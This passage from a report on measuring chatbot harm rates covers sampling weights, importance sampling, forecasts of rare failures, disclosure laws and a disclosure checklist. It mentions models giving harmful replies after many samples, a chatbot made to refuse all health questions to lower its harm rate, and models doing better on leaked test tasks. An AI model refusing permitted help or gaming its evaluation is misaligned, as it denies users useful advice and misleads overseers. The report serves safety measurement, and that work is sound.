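With the right weights, results like these could become an estimate for real users. Suppose 80 percent of a test's simulated users are hard cases, and a model reinforces delusions in 20 percent of conversations with them and 5 percent of conversations with the others. The unweighted test rate is 17 percent. If hard cases make up only 10 percent of real conversations with people who have delusions, the weighted rate is 6.5 percent. If such conversations are in turn 0.1 percent of all traffic, the overall rate is 6.5 per 100,000. (All of these shares are invented.)

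Transluce also released MHUsage, a dataset on how people use ChatGPT and Claude to talk about mental health, based on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It's the most promising public source for the middle step of this calculation, estimating the mix of situations within mental health conversations. But someone would first have to match real conversations to the 157 simulated users, and some real situations may have no counterpart among them. The weights would also describe only ChatGPT and Claude, and people who confide in DeepSeek's or Meta's chatbot may have different problems. The last step requires knowing the share of all traffic that concerns mental health, which depends on how mental health conversations are defined.

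Weights can matter even to someone who only wants to rank models. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, using 809 measures of whether a chatbot is good for its users. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1 percent. Their ranking shifted with the age of the simulated users and with the weights given to the different measures. A model that ranks first under one set of weights may not be the best choice for a school, whose pupils bring a narrower range of situations than the simulated users.

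### When the same prompt is usually safe

Stratified sampling helps when harmful replies cluster in a small part of the traffic. Harm can also be rare because chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to get around their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

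False alarms by the AI judge could explain some of this rise, since even rare ones add up over 10,000 answers. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge raised very few, at least on Olmo's answers.

Ten thousand answers per question is too many for routine testing, so they used importance sampling, which applies the idea behind stratified sampling to a model's answers. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful one by

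probability under the real model / probability under the altered model

Suppose the real model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered one does so one time in five. The altered model gives harmful answers 2,000 times as often, so each one should count as 1/2,000 of a case. About 100 of every 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Together they count as 0.05 of a case, and dividing that by 500 gives the real model's rate of one in 10,000. If the testers had taken 500 answers from the real model instead, they would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. In practice the ratio differs from answer to answer, and the estimate becomes erratic if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer that the real one does.

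In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), so a developer could use it on a closed model but an outside auditor normally couldn't. The tests covered only single questions and models that don't reason before answering.

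The result is also a probability for one prompt, not a harm rate for a chatbot, and rewording the prompt can change it greatly. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but for an innocently reworded version it was 19 percent. To turn such probabilities into a population rate, a tester would again need to know how often people send each kind of prompt.

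### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A developer may also want to know whether a failure that never appeared in testing will appear after launch, when the model receives many more prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they measure the probability, however small, that the model misbehaves. They then look at the ten highest probabilities and at how quickly the maximum rises as the number of prompts grows. On a suitable scale, these points lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to the number of prompts expected in use.

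They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models that are now obsolete. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

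Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one harmful answer appears in a given number of prompts. This chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

The line depends on only ten points, so a different set of test prompts can give a noticeably different forecast. For most of the misuse tests, the researchers also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. This takes little compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues think their method could supply better probabilities for such forecasts.

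The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. They did not study cases where the two differ, and they note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten may be enough for a developer to decide that a failure needs fixing before launch, but it is too coarse to show whether a new model is safer than the last one, since many of the harm rates in OpenAI's study changed by less than a factor of two between releases.

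## What should a published rate have to disclose?

A company that measures harm in its own traffic knows which conversations it left out, how it drew the sample and what its filters had already blocked. The law currently requires it to disclose very little, so readers depend on what it chooses to tell them.

### The case for transparency reports

While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calling for regular reports on chatbot harms. Social media companies already published figures on harmful content. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the need was greater for chatbots, because outsiders can see much of what people post on a social network but not what a chatbot writes to its users.

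They wanted companies to define each category of harmful output, explain how they detect it and report how often people encountered it. Companies would also describe their safeguards and how they enforce their terms of service, and analyze how well both work. The reports would cover people who use a chatbot to hurt others, people who rely on wrong medical, legal or financial advice, and offensive or defamatory content that users didn't request.

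A company could do this by taking a small sample of conversations, using a model to pick out the relevant ones and having people judge those. A model can identify conversations about tax, for example, but an expert has to decide whether the advice was wrong.

This is harder than the essay implies, because measuring rare harms requires large samples and the experts would also have to check some of what the model did not flag. Still, OpenAI has since graded about 1.3 million conversations for its deployment simulation study, which shows that such counting is feasible.

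Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policymakers to require these reports if companies did not publish them voluntarily. They noted that the draft AI Act contained about a dozen transparency measures for the underlying models but none about how people use those models.

### What the law requires now

None of the rules in the table requires a company to publish the share of its chatbot's answers that are harmful.

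| Rule | Rates or counts | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Counts of moderation actions, and the accuracy of automated moderation | No general duty |
| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | Neither | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Neither | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | A yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | None |
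| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Neither | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

The Digital Services Act comes closest. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission named ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, such as assessing risks to minors and users' mental well-being.

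ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and that it is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They think OpenAI's new duties may cover the chat function anyway, as a system related to search. If that argument fails, a bad answer to a suicidal user could fall outside those duties when ChatGPT didn't search the web.

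*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the template for the act's transparency reports. The largest services must report every six months, mark any corrected version as such and keep all versions public for five years. They must state how many government orders they received and how often they acted on content, by category. They must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation, which most published harm rates leave out.

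But these are mostly counts of what a service did about the content it found. If the count doubles, there may be twice as much illegal content, or the service may have become better at finding it.

A standard template doesn't guarantee good data either. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked eight platforms' first reports in the new format and found problems in all eight reports. YouTube, for instance, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Adding every Dutch business and a month's foreign tourists brings the possible total to about 28.5 million. A harm rate per user in the Netherlands using YouTube's figure would therefore be at least 39 percent too low.

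SB 53 and the RAISE Act target catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to thousands of people one at a time would normally not qualify. The voluntary EU code is broader, since a single death can count as a serious incident. But companies can only report the incidents they hear about, and a list of incidents doesn't include the total number of conversations or users needed to calculate a rate.

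SB 243 covers everyday use, but its count of crisis referrals has no denominator either. Like OpenAI's figures on hotline information for teenagers, the count can rise without the chatbot getting better at making referrals. If operators also had to estimate how many conversations warranted a referral, the state could work out how many the chatbot missed.

### Outside evaluators and pollsters

Organisations that test other companies' models have begun to set their own rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for outside evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises these conditions as enough access to the model, enough time and computing power, evaluators' control over their methods and conclusions, and transparent methods.

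SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has published how it applies it. It discloses who paid for an assessment and which versions of the model it could use, and it says publicly if its access was too limited. Developers see the report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions. Transluce published an AEF-1 disclosure with its evaluation of responses to people in crisis, along with a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

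Such disclosures used to be uncommon. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

Developers' own reports also vary in how much they disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared them with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another.

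AEF-1 shows whether evaluators were free and equipped to do their work, but not whether their results represent ordinary use. For that, opinion polling is a better model, since pollsters also estimate a share of a large population from a sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research doesn't certify that a poll is good, but it expects its members to disclose enough for readers to judge. They must say who paid for the poll and who conducted it, give the exact wording of the questions, and describe the population and how they recruited respondents. They must also give the dates, the sample size, the precision of the results and any weighting.

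Chatbot companies would have to disclose more than pollsters do. People in a poll answer for themselves, but a detector decides whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, so readers need to know how often the detector is wrong. Pollsters can check their samples against a census, while only the company knows what its traffic looks like.

### A minimum list

Each of these eleven items prevents a particular misreading.

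1. The event and its severity threshold. Without the rule and some borderline examples, readers can't tell whether "unsafe" means an overconfident recipe or encouragement to commit suicide.
2. How cases were found. Readers may otherwise take a shortage of complaints for a shortage of bad answers.
3. The denominator and period. A share of messages is easily mistaken for a share of people, and a weekly figure for a yearly one.
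4. The population and exclusions, with the share of traffic that each exclusion removed. Otherwise a business customer may apply a rate for consumer chats to an office tool that the company never sampled.
5. The sampling method and weights. These show whether a high rate reflects ordinary use or a test full of risky prompts.
6. Detector error, meaning sensitivity, specificity and the number of human labels behind them. A company with a poor detector can otherwise appear to have a safe chatbot, or a dangerous one.
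7. Raw counts and an interval. In October 2025, OpenAI reported "over 95% reliability" in long, difficult conversations without saying how many it had tested. If the result was 96 out of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from about 90 to 98 percent. With 9,600 out of 10,000, it would be between 95.6 and 96.4 percent.
8. Whether filters had already acted. Readers might otherwise compare one company's unfiltered model with another's finished app.
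9. An absolute level beside any relative change. A 65 percent fall sounds like a problem mostly solved, even if one answer in six is still bad.
10. The model version, the dates and any changes in the traffic mix. Without them, a new model may get the credit for a school holiday. The rate may also describe a product that no longer exists, since, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.
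11. Who measured the rate and who can check it. A list of partners can look like independent confirmation when it isn't. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks and translated test data, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

### Three claims checked against the list

The table checks the live-traffic figures in three documents against the list: Meta AI's 2022 post on BlenderBot 3, OpenAI's October 2025 post on users in distress, and the July 2026 study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. "Partly" means the document gives some of the information but not enough to rule out the misreading.

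| Item | Meta AI, 2022 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Williams and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and threshold | Partly: "inappropriate" has no definition | Partly: describes the categories but not the full rules | Partly: one line for each category |
| How found | Disclosed: user flags | Partly: mentions a detection system but doesn't describe it | Disclosed: AI graders |
| Denominator and period | Partly: unclear whose messages count | Partly: users or messages, in an unnamed week | Disclosed: replies, with exact dates |
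| Population and exclusions | Partly: US adults who agreed not to provoke the bot | Missing | Partly: lists the exclusions but not their size |
| Sampling and weights | Partly: feedback from 25 percent of participants | Missing | Disclosed: uniform random sample |
| Detector error | Missing | Missing: warns of false positives but gives no rates | Missing: calls the graders validated but gives no rates |
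| Counts and interval | Partly: a rounded total, no interval | Missing | Partly: rounded sample sizes, error bars in charts |
| Filters | Partly: describes them but not how many replies they replaced | Missing | Missing |
| Absolute level | Disclosed | Missing for the quality of replies | Disclosed |
| Version, dates and mix | Partly: model and launch date | Partly: dates the old version, says nothing about the mix | Disclosed: includes an estimate of the effect of traffic changes |
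| Who measured, who can check | Partly: Meta AI, which promised to release data | Partly: OpenAI, with no outside check of live figures | Partly: OpenAI, with forecasts registered publicly |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, OpenAI's October post gives more detail about its tests than about live traffic, and it gives the number of replies that clinicians compared. Meta AI's post uses different denominators, reporting rude or inappropriate replies as a share of responses but nonsensical ones as a share of users.

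Meta AI disclosed more about its BlenderBot 3 figure than OpenAI did about its own in October 2025, but the figure was still a poor measurement because users had flagged only about 5 percent of the chatbot's inappropriate messages. The disclosure did let readers see that the figure depended on volunteers clicking a button, which was a reason to distrust it.

None of the three documents gives the detector's error rates. A company could start with little effort by having people check a random sample of the flagged replies. Williams and colleagues report disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. If reviewers confirmed 80 percent of the sampled flags (an invented share), readers would know that the rate was at least about 88 per 100,000 by the reviewers' standard. To estimate how much the detector missed, reviewers would need to check a second, larger sample of replies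 it had passed.

Williams and colleagues also show the value of committing to figures before seeing the results. In their registered plan, they gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, when the correct figure was 267.7. The error made their method look better than it was. They corrected it and published the test results from before and after the corrections. If a company doesn't register its figures publicly, it could fix or introduce such an error without anybody noticing.

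### Privacy, attackers and lawsuits

Companies have a good reason not to publish conversations, since people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Reporting a harm rate requires only totals, but even a total can identify someone if it counts three cases in a small country. Companies can combine small groups or publish a range instead of an exact count. They can also respect users' choice to opt out of data sharing and still report what share of traffic those users produce.

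Measuring detector error is harder to reconcile with privacy because someone has to read real conversations. In the worst cases, a stranger would read about a user's suicidal thoughts. Removing names helps but doesn't make a detailed life story anonymous. A company could ask users for specific permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Some loss of either privacy or accuracy seems unavoidable.

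Disclosure could also help attackers if a company publishes the cut-offs of its filters or the kinds of prompt that get past them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness about methods and limits. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it also says evaluators should withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks, an approach called "selective disclosure".

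Most of the listed disclosures are harmless by this standard. An attacker learns almost nothing from the sampling dates or the number of conversations. Publishing detector error is riskier when the company uses the same classifier to measure harm and to block it, because attackers could target the categories where its sensitivity is low. In that case, the company could publish a combined figure for several categories and give the details to an auditor.

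Legal risk is a stronger objection. A company that publishes how many unsafe answers its chatbot gave to suicidal users gives evidence to anyone who sues it, while a competitor that publishes nothing looks safer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies that stay silent will damage their reputations once people recognise the benefits of transparency. That may be too optimistic, since customers rarely notice when a company hasn't published a figure.

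Voluntary disclosure may also discourage measurement. Courts can order a company to hand over internal figures, so it may be legally safer for the company never to collect them. Requiring every large company to measure the same things would remove that advantage. Lawmakers could borrow from US drug regulation, which lets a company report a side effect without admitting that its drug caused it. Under a similar rule for chatbots, reporting a harm would not be an admission that the chatbot caused it, but the company would remain liable for the harm.

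### Gaming, cost and the single number

When a harm rate affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to lower it by the easiest means. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 harmful replies in 100,000, or 0.20 percent. If the company adds 50,000 automatic follow-up messages, such as "Would you like to know more?", and counts them as replies, the rate falls to 0.13 percent. The company could also make the chatbot refuse every question about health, which would reduce both dangerous and useful advice.

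Readers can detect the first trick if a company publishes the denominator, and the second if it publishes a refusal rate beside the harm rate. When a company changes its definition or its detector, it should report the rate under both the old and new versions for at least one period. Tests need a different safeguard, such as SecureBio's practice of keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them.

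Cost is a problem for small developers. Labelling 10,000 replies at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, and clinicians are expensive. But most items on the list only require a company to write down what it already did. A small developer could also label 3,000 random replies and, if none were harmful, report an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the harm rate.

The Digital Services Act's basic reporting duty doesn't apply to micro or small enterprises, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For harm rates, size is a poor guide to risk, since a small companion app for lonely teenagers may be more dangerous per user than a large office assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor would give priority to general-purpose apps and apps for high-risk settings such as medicine, which seems a better rule. For open models, they would put the duty on the companies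 that host them, because the developers can't see what people do with a downloaded copy.

Hardly anyone will read all eleven items, so it helps to fit several of them into the sentence that gives the rate. Journalists will quote one number whatever the company publishes, and a parent choosing an app doesn't want a table of exclusions. For example: "In two weeks of March 2026, an OpenAI grader found disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 sampled ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.4." This sentence includes the event, the denominator, the period, the model and who did the counting. A longer version could add that sampling error alone puts the figure between about 102 and 118. The rest can go in a linked document for the few people who will use it, as pollsters do with their tables.

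### What only an auditor should see

A company can publish a summary of every item on the list. Some of the evidence behind the summaries should go only to an auditor:

- the sampled conversations and the human labels
- results for groups so small that they could identify someone
- the prompts and techniques that got past the filters
- filter cut-offs, and error rates for individual categories where these would help attackers

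Some laws already let companies withhold sensitive details from public reports. Under the Digital Services Act, a large service can remove confidential information from its public risk and audit reports if it gives regulators the full versions and explains the removals. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years.

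The public then has to trust the auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests protecting confidential material with measures such as company-managed devices and activity logs, but warns that too much control over evaluators' access or notes could undermine their independence. Auditors also face financial pressure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating who pays from who evaluates as a central question of financial independence.

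In Europe, existing rules may provide some of the necessary access. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. The Commission has also drafted rules for its own evaluations under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), these rules would give it access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. That would help the Commission test what a model can do, but it would also need a sample of conversations to check a live harm rate.

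The auditor should draw the sample itself, from all traffic before the company excludes anything, as far as privacy law allows. For rare harms, it could use a stratified sample labelled by independent reviewers. The auditor could then publish its own estimate and interval beside the company's rate, without releasing any conversations.
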